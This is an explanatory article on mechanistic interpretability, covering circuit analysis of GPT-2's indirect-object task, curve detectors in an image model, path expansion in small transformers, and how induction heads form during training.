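# Circuit analysis and training dynamics: explaining how a neural network computes an answer

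## What a circuit explanation is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Engineers write the training procedure that sets those numbers, but nobody writes the steps the trained network uses to turn a question into an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

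A circuit explanation identifies the parts of a neural network that produce a single behaviour and describes what each part does. Researchers test the explanation by interfering with those parts and measuring the output. In the related study of training dynamics, they investigate when and why such a circuit formed.

### Training

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. They start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Most of the networks in this literature are language models, which take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The loss measures how badly a model does this. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, averaged over many positions in the training text. At a single position, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a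 loss of 4.6.

Gradient descent is the method that lowers the loss. For each weight, the training program calculates how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly (the gradient), and then moves the weight a little way in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A training step is one such update of all the weights, computed on one batch of text, and a long run has hundreds of thousands of steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through. The update rule contains nothing about names, grammar or any algorithm, so whatever procedure the finished weights carry out developed through many small adjustments.

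### One prompt through a transformer

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the natural next word is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied sentences of this form in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and called the task of completing them indirect object identification. The task suits circuit work because, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) points out, the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and a researcher can vary the names, places and objects in a controlled way.

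GPT-2 small first cuts the text into tokens, which here are the thirteen words and the comma. It looks up a list of 768 numbers, a vector, for each token and adds a second vector for the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every later layer reads from and adds to. Twelve layers follow, each with an attention half and an MLP half. Each half reads the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. Since the layers only ever add, the final value at any position is a plain sum:

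final stream = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and the layers affect one another only through it. (Each layer also rescales the stream before reading it, a step called layer normalisation, which circuit work often folds into the neighbouring weights.)

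An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. GPT-2 small has twelve in each layer, 144 in all. At the final "to", a head computes a short vector called a query from the stream at that position. It also computes a key and a value from the stream at every position so far. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then uses those weights to average the values, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at "to". If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on "Mary", most of what it adds at "to" usually comes from Mary's position. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads (determined by queries and keys) is separate from what it copies (determined by values and the output matrix), so a researcher can study each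 on its own. Because heads are the only route between positions, any explanation of how "Mary" becomes the prediction at the end of the sentence has to include at least one head that carries information forward.

The MLP half processes each position separately. In GPT-2 small, it has 3,072 neurons per layer, four times the 768 numbers in the stream. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of those 768 numbers and passes it through a nonlinear function that pushes most negative values close to zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The layer multiplies the neuron's fixed output vector by this activation and adds the product to the stream.

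After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at "to" into logits, one raw score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

For this prompt, the logit difference is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". If the two logits were 17 and 14, the difference would be 3, and the model would give "Mary" e³, or about twenty, times the probability of "John". Researchers often prefer this measure to the probability of "Mary" because it isolates the choice between the two names. A head that raised the logits of all first names equally would make "Mary" more probable but leave the logit difference unchanged. Because the stream is additive, the logit difference also splits into one contribution from each head and each MLP layer, as long as the last rescaling step is held fixed.

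### The computation graph and its subgraphs

A computation graph represents a network as nodes, which are its parts, and edges, which show where one part takes another's output as input. In a transformer, each part takes as input the sum of all earlier parts' outputs, so in principle an edge runs from each part to every part in a later layer. A circuit is a subgraph that a researcher considers responsible for a particular behaviour.

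Researchers choose what counts as a part. With whole attention and MLP layers as nodes, GPT-2 small has 24 of them, plus an input and an output. Splitting the attention layers into heads gives 156, and also splitting the MLP layers into neurons gives about 37,000. Wang and colleagues also treat the same head at two token positions as two nodes, since a head may do different jobs at the second "John" and at the final "to". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits over MLP neurons. Other researchers use learned features, which come from a second network trained to re-express activations in units that are easier to interpret. A coarse node may do many unrelated things, so finer nodes are easier to describe individually, but there are far more of them to connect.

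A subgraph explains a behaviour only when each node has a described job and the jobs together would produce that behaviour. For the Mary prompt, Wang and colleagues give a procedure that would produce the right answer: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Discarding whichever name came last and outputting the other would work equally well. The two procedures agree on every sentence built to this pattern, even with the first two names swapped, because the repeated name is always also the last. They disagree on text where the repeated name is not the last one. Scoring on the original pattern therefore can't distinguish them, but they need different information inside the network, one about repetition and the other about recency, and anyone giving a circuit explanation has to claim that the network uses a particular one.

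### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this token is a person's name". In the simplest case, a single neuron is active when the property is present and inactive otherwise. More generally, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a feature as corresponding to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in a layer. The amount of the feature present on a given input is the dot product of the layer's activations with that direction. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to be causally relevant, so that raising or suppressing it changes the behaviour tied to the concept.

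Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which makes circuits harder to read neuron by neuron. The forum explainer *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of two connected neurons that each encode five features. All 25 feature-to-feature connections between them share a single weight, so it is hard to tell from the size of that weight which connection matters.

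Superposition, the leading hypothesis about where such neurons come from, holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. The essay *The Story So Far* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Three neurons gain nothing from this, since they form only three pairs, but ten neurons form 45 pairs, and the 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small form about 4.7 million. If cat and chair are both present, however, all three neurons fire and bread appears to be present too, so the scheme works best when few features are active at once. In real networks, the hypothesis concerns directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. A space with many dimensions can hold far more of these directions than it has dimensions, though they interfere with each other slightly.

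Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because such neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons for every feature.

### Three ways to remove a part

Ablating a part means removing its contribution and seeing what happens to the output. The three common ways to do this can give different answers. Suppose one number in a head's output is 6 on the Mary prompt, averages 5 over many similar prompts, and is 4 on a prompt with other names.

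Zero ablation sets the number to 0. This changes it by 6, and most of that change has nothing to do with Mary. Later layers whose weights adapted to a steady value near 5 may produce errors because of the unrelated change alone. Wang and colleagues object to zero ablation on these grounds. They call zero an arbitrary value and found that using it gave noisy results.

Mean ablation sets the number to its average, 5. This removes the information that varies across the averaged prompts and keeps what they share, so the choice of prompts matters. An average over sentences like the Mary prompt would preserve the fact that one name occurs twice, which the model may be using as a clue. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three different names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave an apple to".

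Resample ablation replaces the number with its value on another input, here 4. The network produces this value itself, so later layers are less likely to receive a value outside their normal range. However, the replacement also carries information from the other input, which may push the output towards a different answer as well as away from the original one.

Activation patching finds the parts of a network that matter by replacing an activation with one from a different run and measuring the change in output. A proposed circuit's faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour remains after ablating everything outside the circuit.

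### How a circuit differs from a saliency map or a probe

People also use two older tools to explain what a network does. One is a saliency map, which scores each piece of the input by how sensitive the output is to it, usually using gradients. On the Mary prompt, it might highlight "Mary" and the second "John". The map relates words in the prompt to the prediction but omits the steps in between, so the repetition-based and recency-based procedures described earlier could both produce the same map.

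A probe does examine the network's internals. It is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to predict some property from the network's activations. For example, a probe might predict from the residual stream at the second "John" whether that name has appeared before. If it succeeds, the information is present at that point, but later layers may not use it. The information could be a by-product of some other computation, and the model might choose "Mary" in the same way without it. Because a probe finds only a correlation between activations and a property, a researcher has to intervene to test whether the model uses the information, for instance by altering the stream along the probe's direction and checking whether the logit difference changes. In their survey, Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if it engages with the model's internals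 and supports a causal claim about them through intervention.

### Two questions about the same network

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most interpretability research goes no further than explaining how a finished network computes an answer. They say it is useful to explain why a model did something on a given input, but more scientific to ask why the model developed the behaviour at all. In their view, answering that question means treating a trained model as a snapshot of a process that unfolds over time.

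For the Mary prompt, the first question is which heads and neurons bring the right name to the end of the sentence. The second is at what training step those parts acquired their roles, and why. For example, something in the data, the loss or the architecture may have led gradient descent to a procedure based on repetition, when one based on recency would have scored as well on such sentences. Researchers study this second question by examining successive checkpoints from one training run, or by training several networks under different conditions and comparing the circuits that form.

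This second study goes by several names. Biderman and colleagues call it training dynamics, and "learning dynamics" means much the same. "Developmental interpretability" usually refers to a programme that looks for distinct stages in training and a mathematical account of them. Barez and colleagues separate it from "interpretability across time", which aims to predict how a model will turn out and to intervene during training, though in practice the methods overlap heavily.

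Neither question is easy to settle alone. Barez and colleagues cite Naomi Saphra's argument that anyone who studies only the last checkpoint may misunderstand what the structures in it do or how they arose. A researcher who wants to find out when a circuit formed also needs a description of the circuit precise enough to look for it at every checkpoint.

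## 2020–2021: Reading algorithms from a network's weights

The first circuits described in detail were in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014 to sort photographs into a thousand categories. As Barez and colleagues recount, researchers already knew that early layers of such networks respond to edges and deeper layers to more complex patterns. In *Zoom In*, published in March 2020, Chris Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI asked how the weights combine simple detectors into complex ones.

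Olah's group made three speculative claims. The first was that features are the basic units of a network and that researchers can understand them. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also understand. The third, universality, was that analogous features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. The group compared these with the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which lasted and one of which was badly wrong.

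### Circuits in an image model

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons over a small patch of the image, using the same weights at every location, and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The connection between two neurons in neighbouring layers is therefore a small grid of weights, such as five by five, which are positive where the earlier neuron excites the later one and negative where it inhibits it.

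One neuron in the middle of the network responds to cars. Its inputs include a window detector, a car-body detector and a wheel detector in the previous layer. The window weights are positive at the top of the input patch and negative at the bottom, and the wheel weights are the reverse. The car-body weights are positive, most strongly towards the bottom. An upside-down car would put its wheels and windows on negative weights, so it should excite the neuron much less. *Zoom In* stresses that circuit claims like this are falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing a weight.

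InceptionV1 has a clean car neuron in one layer, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah's group took this as evidence for superposition, since the network had already isolated the feature before mixing it with something else.

A longer circuit, spanning four layers, detects dog heads. Separate pathways detect heads facing left and right, and each inhibits the other. Both then feed neurons that respond to heads facing either way. A network could have detected dog heads more crudely, by responding to fur, eyes and a snout in any arrangement, and Olah's group were somewhat surprised that gradient descent had produced the more precise circuit.

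### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

The most thoroughly checked circuit is simpler. In it, ten neurons in an earlier layer respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Their main inputs are line detectors and cruder curve detectors. The positive weights from a crude detector to a full one at the same orientation lie along a curve. At each point on that curve, a short segment at the matching orientation excites the full detector, while crude detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it.

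*Zoom In* gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four concern behaviour. An image optimised to excite one of the neurons contains curves, and so do the photographs that excite it most. The neuron also responds to artificially drawn curves, and rotating a photograph shifts the activity from one detector to the next. The other three arguments concern weights. The incoming weights form a readable algorithm, later neurons use the output to detect circles and spirals, and a person can write a working copy of that algorithm. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article, adds that the neurons have no meaningful second function.

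In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a copy of a network's curve-detecting circuit. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, one of them set the copy's weights without looking at the original network. In the copy, edge filters feed detectors for short line fragments, which feed detectors for lines and early curves, which feed the full curve detectors. The copy has around 50,000 parameters, but many of its neurons are rotated versions of one another, and Shah estimates that this symmetry reduces the amount to understand about fiftyfold.

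The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations approximately as the natural ones did, but they were less robust to changes of colour and texture. The described algorithm is therefore enough to detect clean curves, but InceptionV1 does something more. The natural circuit also has many smaller weights whose role Olah's group did not understand, and these may provide some of the missing robustness.

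Dividing the representation into ten separate detectors may also be a mistake. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found in *Structuring Sparsity* that the curve neurons all read from one continuous, low-dimensional shape in activation space.

In 2020 the evidence for universality was anecdotal, as *Zoom In* acknowledges. Four image networks with different designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50) all contained curve detectors and neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. A couple of such low-level features also formed in models trained on pictures of places instead of objects. This evidence concerns only features. To show that circuits recur, a researcher would need to find matching features over several layers of several models, and then the same weights between them. If circuits are universal, researchers could build a catalogue that applies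 to new models instead of starting again with each one.

### Logits as a sum over paths

Language models needed a different method. The weights between two InceptionV1 neurons are fixed, but in a transformer, how much one word influences another depends on attention, which changes with the text. By late 2021 Olah was at Anthropic, another AI company, where Elhage and colleagues simplified the problem by removing the MLP layers and setting layer normalisation aside. They studied models with zero, one and two layers of attention.

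Let t be a list with a 1 in the current token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The matrix E converts it into the starting vector of the residual stream, and U converts the stream into logits. A model with no layers computes:

logits = U E t

Such a model can only learn which token tends to follow which, for example "Obama" after "Barack".

Now add one attention layer, and let V and O be a head's value and output matrices. Once the attention weights are known, every step is multiplication or addition, so the whole expression expands into a sum:

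logits at position n = U E tₙ + sum over heads and positions j of [Aₙⱼ × (U O V E) tⱼ]

Here Aₙⱼ is the share of a head's attention that goes from position n to position j. Each term is one path from an input token to the output. The first is the direct path, which skips the attention layer. Each of the others passes through one head.

The matrix U O V E is the head's expanded OV matrix. It has an entry for every pair of tokens, which gives the change in the second token's logit if the head attends fully to the first. A second matrix determines the attention. The query at position n is Q E tₙ and the key at position j is K E tⱼ, so their dot product is:

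score = tₙᵀ (Eᵀ Qᵀ K E) tⱼ

The matrix in brackets is the expanded QK matrix. Position information adds further terms. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each expanded matrix has 2.5 billion entries.

### A skip-trigram in numbers

A head in a one-layer model therefore works with three tokens: an earlier token it attends to, the current token, and the token whose logit it changes. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram. Their examples include "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay".

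Suppose the text so far is "keep it in" or "keep it at". Let the QK score for "keep" be 3 when the current token is "in" and 2 when it is "at", and let the other two tokens score 0. Softmax gives "keep" an attention weight of e³/(e³ + 2) = 0.91 in the first case and e²/(e² + 2) = 0.79 in the second. Let the OV entries from "keep" be 2 for both "mind" and "bay", and let the other tokens contribute nothing.

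| Text so far | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep it in | 0.91 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| keep it at | 0.79 | 1.57 | 1.57 |

The head makes "keep it in mind" and "keep it at bay" more likely, but it does the same for "keep it in bay" and "keep it at mind". In a table of these phrases with a row for each preposition and a column for each final word, changing a QK score scales a whole row, and changing an OV entry scales a whole column. Since attention weights are always positive, no setting can raise the two correct phrases without raising the two wrong ones.

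The direct path can help a little. If it adds 1 to the logit for "mind" after "in", the logits become 2.82 and 1.82, and "mind" is e, or about 2.7, times as probable as "bay". But the head still makes "bay" about six times as probable relative to a word it doesn't affect. The direct path also raises "mind" after every "in", whether or not "keep" came earlier. Giving each phrase its own head would fix the error but use up an extra head. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models, and think the model is probably better off overall accepting them to save heads.

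Most heads in these models copy. If "Ralph" appeared earlier in the text, a head may raise the logit of "Ralph" as the next token or, if the current token is the fragment "R", the logit of "alph". To detect copying automatically, Elhage and colleagues looked for positive eigenvalues in the OV matrix, which roughly indicate groups of tokens that raise their own logits. By this measure, 10 of 12 heads in one model were copying, though they caution that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

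### Three ways for heads to compose

In a two-layer model, the second layer's heads read a stream that already contains the first layer's output. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways an earlier head can affect a later one. In Q-composition, the earlier head changes the later head's queries, and in K-composition it changes the keys. Both affect where the later head attends. In V-composition, the earlier head changes the values, which affects what the later head copies.

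V-composition creates a new kind of path that runs through two heads. Its effect on the logits is U O₂ V₂ O₁ V₁ E, weighted by the product of the two attention patterns. Elhage and colleagues call the pair of heads a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, the pair carries information from two tokens back. Two layers of twelve heads each would give 144 such pairs, but in the two-layer model they examined, these paths did little to lower the loss.

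K-composition mattered much more. One first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token. Several later heads read its output through their keys, which made them induction heads, the heads that continue text that has appeared before. The diagram as first published showed almost no other composition because of a bug in the code that calculated it. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

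### What the expansion leaves out

Path expansion relies on linearity, meaning that processing a sum gives the same result as processing its parts separately and adding the results. MLP neurons are not linear. For example, a neuron might output zero for any negative input and leave positive inputs unchanged. If one path contributes 3 and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs 1. Processing the two contributions separately would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3. So how much each path adds to the output depends on the other paths.

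MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. A researcher can expand the paths into a neuron and the paths from the last MLP layer to the logits, but connecting the two requires knowing what the neuron represents. Elhage and colleagues had little success finding neurons they could interpret.

Even where the expansion is exact, a large entry may have no function. Multiplying one part's output weights by a later part's input weights gives a virtual weight, which is the first part's direct effect on the second through the residual stream. Because tokens and features overlap in the stream, as in superposition, some unrelated pairs have substantial virtual weights. Virtual weights that are useless or harmful are called interference weights.

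### Interference weights in a one-layer model

In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic tested individual weights for this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer on English text and code, with 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. They left out layer normalisation so that the matrix products would be exact. Because MLP neurons are often polysemantic, they replaced the neurons with a transcoder, a wider and sparser substitute trained to reproduce the MLP layer's output, and tracked its remaining error separately. Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits gave about 331 million virtual weights.

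They scored these in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how far the model's output probabilities would move if a weight were absent. For a weight w that feeds directly into a logit, the formula is:

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of [s² × p(1 − p)]

Here, s is the activation of the weight's source and p is the probability the model gives to the target token. Suppose two weights start from the same token. One has size 4 and points to a token with probability 0.00001, and the other has size 1 and points to a token with probability 0.3. The smaller weight scores about 1,300 times higher, because the other paths have already made the larger weight's target so improbable that the larger weight barely affects the model's output.

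Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when a researcher ablates the weight, so a negative value means the weight was harmful. This is the more direct test of function, but it takes far more computation, so Turner and colleagues estimated it for samples of weights.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the model has to predict "E" after "IN". On the direct path, the largest weight from "IN" points to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is harmful, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the strongest weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" to second place, behind "T", which is the more common continuation. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest weights pointed to sensible continuations and were helpful.

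Almost all of the model's most effective weights were helpful, and the strongest were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so the score can't separate them there. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the model's loss by only 0.01, from about 3.4, and removing the least effective 85% raised it by 0.07.

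That still leaves around 50 million weights for a one-layer model. In a random sample of 7,765, nearly half had positive average helpfulness, so a better filter probably could not reduce the number much without losing something useful. The number needed depends heavily on how much loss is acceptable. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and about 13.6% account for 99%. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the same computation might need far fewer connections if it were described in terms of units such as languages or parts of speech.

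## From 2022: Induction heads and their sudden appearance in training

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in a two-layer model. After a sequence A B … A, these heads make B more likely to come next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed such heads through the training of 34 language models and found that they form abruptly (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). Much of the later work is about why this happens so suddenly.

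### The circuit, position by position

Given the text "Mrs Dursley was thin. Mrs", the circuit predicts "Dursley" using two heads, one in an early layer and one in a later layer. In this example, each word and the full stop is a separate token.

The early head is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the preceding token and writes that token's identity into the residual stream, in directions separate from those that encode the current token.

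| Position | Token | Written by the previous-token head | Matches the final "Mrs"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | Dursley | Mrs | yes |
| 3 | was | Dursley | no |
| 4 | thin | was | no |
| 5 | . | thin | no |
| 6 | Mrs | . | no |

The later head is the induction head. At position 6, its query comes from the current token, "Mrs". Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the best match is at position 2, and the induction head puts most of its attention there. It then copies the token at that position, which raises the logit for "Dursley".

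A single layer can't do this, because an attention score depends only on what the residual stream holds at two positions. Before any head has run, position 2 holds "Dursley" but no information about the "Mrs" before it. With two layers, the circuit works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism for induction in GPT-2. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and retrieves that occurrence's position. The induction head shifts the position forward by one and attends to the token there.

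To find induction heads in larger models, the team defined them by behaviour. They fed each model 25 random tokens repeated four times, so that knowing which words usually go together would not help. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention given to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. In A B … A, this is the attention from the second A to B. A head with a score near 1 attends almost nowhere else. An induction head must also copy, which means its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Some heads in the larger models match prefixes but lower that logit, so they don't count as induction heads.

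### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know whether induction heads explain in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured this as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th.

The models included small ones with one to six layers, some without MLP layers, and six larger ones with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, the measure rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in a narrow window early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The paper also gives a range of 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models. A difference of 0.4 means that the probability the model gives the correct token is, on geometric average, about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window. One-layer models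 showed neither change.

The loss curve has a visible bump at this point. Elsewhere the loss falls more and more slowly, but here it briefly falls faster. Since the curve averages over a huge number of tokens, whatever changed must affect a lot of text. In the first paragraph of Harry Potter, for example, a model got much better during the phase change at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that had already appeared. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley", and an induction head would predict "Dursley" again.

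### Causal evidence in small models, correlation in large ones

The two changes may share a cause. The phase change may be when a model first learns to combine layers, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form at once. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility themselves and ran two kinds of intervention.

The first changed the architecture. In a "smeared key" model, each head can mix the key at one position with the key from the position before:

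new key at j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. The key at "Dursley" can now contain "Mrs" without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that small models were missing the ability to match on the preceding token, but it doesn't show that large models rely on that ability alone.

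The second intervention was ablation. The team ran a model and saved all its attention patterns, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the saved patterns held fixed. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but interactions between heads and MLP layers can make it hard to judge how much each head contributes.

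They ran no ablations on the six larger models, for which they had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each. The evidence for those models is timing, similarity to the small models and a few examples. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 also attended to the appropriate next word when the text repeated a sentence in another language. Another attended to earlier examples of the same category in a made-up labelling task, with about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. These heads seem to match on meaning as well as on exact tokens, but a few examples can't establish what produces most in-context learning in a model of that size.

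The measure settles at about 0.4 whether a model has two layers or forty, because large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. The mechanism could therefore change later in training while the score stays constant.

Even in small models, the simple description is incomplete. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the circuit in a comment published with the Olsson paper. Replacing a previous-token head's attention with a perfect version avoided 99% of the increase in loss caused by ablating the head. Replacing an induction head's attention with a rule for exact A B … A matches, plus attention to the first token, avoided about 65%. Allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10 percentage points.

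### Why the circuit forms abruptly

Gradient descent changes weights gradually, so a sudden drop in loss needs explaining. A plausible explanation is that the previous-token head and the induction head are of little use without each other. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) tested this by intervening during training.

In one experiment, a two-layer, attention-only transformer was trained on short sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", where A and B are images of handwritten characters and 0 and 1 are labels. The network had to give the label that went with A. It couldn't memorise the answers because the pairing of characters and labels changed at random between sequences. At first it learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, and its accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time. Then accuracy rose to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

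Their explanation starts from a toy model in which three quantities matter only through their product. With single numbers in place of their vectors, the loss is:

loss = ½ × (1 − abc)²

The gradient for a has size (1 − abc) × bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the gradient is about 0.01, and at first training barely moves any of them. As each one grows, it increases the gradients for the other two, so training speeds up and the loss drops suddenly. If b and c are already at 1, the gradient for a starts at 0.9, and the loss falls quickly from the first step and then levels off.

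Singh and colleagues looked for the network's equivalents of a, b and c by clamping, which means forcing chosen activations to the values a working circuit would produce. They clamped these activations from the first step of training and let the rest of the network learn. For these runs they kept only one head in the second layer.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
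| nothing | everything | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| previous-token attention pattern | everything else | much the same |
| complete previous-token step | matching and copying | sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| previous-token step and matching | copying | smooth fall |
| copying | previous-token step and matching | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
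| previous-token step and copying | matching | nearly smooth fall |

They concluded that three subcircuits interact: the previous-token step, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier researchers had focused on the first two and assumed that copying was easy. Clamping provides stronger evidence than checkpoints because researchers can change one part of the learning process and measure the effect on the rest. But these experiments used a small network on an artificial task, and did not show that the same three subcircuits determine when induction heads appear in a language model.

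Ablating heads one at a time in these experiments would also have wrongly suggested that most of them did nothing. The normal network had eight heads in its second layer, and several became induction heads. Removing only the strongest left accuracy at about 98%, and so did keeping the strongest and removing all the others. Each head could learn the task when it was the only one in its layer, but more slowly, so the spare heads seem to speed up training even though the finished network doesn't need them.

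### Simpler solutions and the data

A network may also stay on a plateau because it has found an easier solution that partly works. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* using Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. They generated each training sequence from a new chain, usually with two or three possible symbols, so the network had to work out the probabilities from the sequence itself.

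The best strategy is to count what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. With k possible symbols, the estimate is:

probability of j after i = (times j followed i + 1) / (times anything followed i + k)

If there are three symbols and the current one has been followed seven times, five of them by symbol 1, the estimated probability that symbol 1 comes next is (5 + 1)/(7 + 3), or 6/10. A two-layer transformer learned to make this estimate with what Edelman and colleagues call a statistical induction head. The head attends to every token that came after an earlier copy of the current one, so symbols that followed it more often get more total weight.

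The network learned this in stages. It first gave all symbols equal probability, then predicted each symbol according to how often it had appeared in the sequence, and, after a plateau, switched quickly to counting pairs. One-layer networks never made this switch. When each symbol depended on the previous two, networks with three heads per layer went through a further stage of the same kind.

To find out whether the middle stage helped or hindered learning, they trained networks on chains for which overall symbol frequencies carried no information. These networks learned to count pairs much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain, which suggests that the frequency strategy had slowed the others down. Their analysis of a simplified model explains this by how the gradient acts on each layer. It only weakly pushes the first layer to look one token back until the second layer has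 begun to match tokens correctly, and in the meantime it pushes the model towards counting frequencies. The evidence that the second layer learns first is less clear in real transformers.

The data affects timing in other ways too. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, more kinds of character delayed the phase change by slowing the matching step, and more labels delayed it by slowing the copying step. They cite Reddy (2023) among several earlier works that connected properties of the training data to when in-context learning emerges. Reddy also found that induction heads formed suddenly in a three-layer network, but relied on progress measures, which are quantities tracked inside the network during training. Singh and colleagues point out that such measures show only which changes happen together.

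*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proved that in a simplified transformer, training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of all possible weight settings. In the paper's experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head. The time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length, so doubling a long context makes the head take about four times as long to appear.

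### Function-vector heads and few-shot learning

In-context learning also commonly means few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several worked examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, and the model has to complete a new one. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged this meaning but chose the loss-based measure because it doesn't depend on which tasks a researcher picks. Others later treated induction heads as the main mechanism for few-shot learning too. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that in most models the main mechanism is a different group of heads.

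Function-vector heads are attention heads whose outputs represent the task as a whole. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt recorded each head's average output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was, and replaced the head's output with its recorded average. A head's function-vector score is how far this moves the model back towards the right answer.

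They compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven models the groups had no heads in common, and in the other five they overlapped by 5 to 15%. However, heads in each group typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other group's score. Ablating the top induction heads may therefore also remove some function-vector heads.

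Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by mean-ablating heads of one kind while leaving the top heads of the other kind intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two groups mattered about equally.

On the loss-based measure, by contrast, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew. This work therefore doesn't challenge the causal results for small attention-only models, but it weakens the case for extending them to few-shot learning in larger models.

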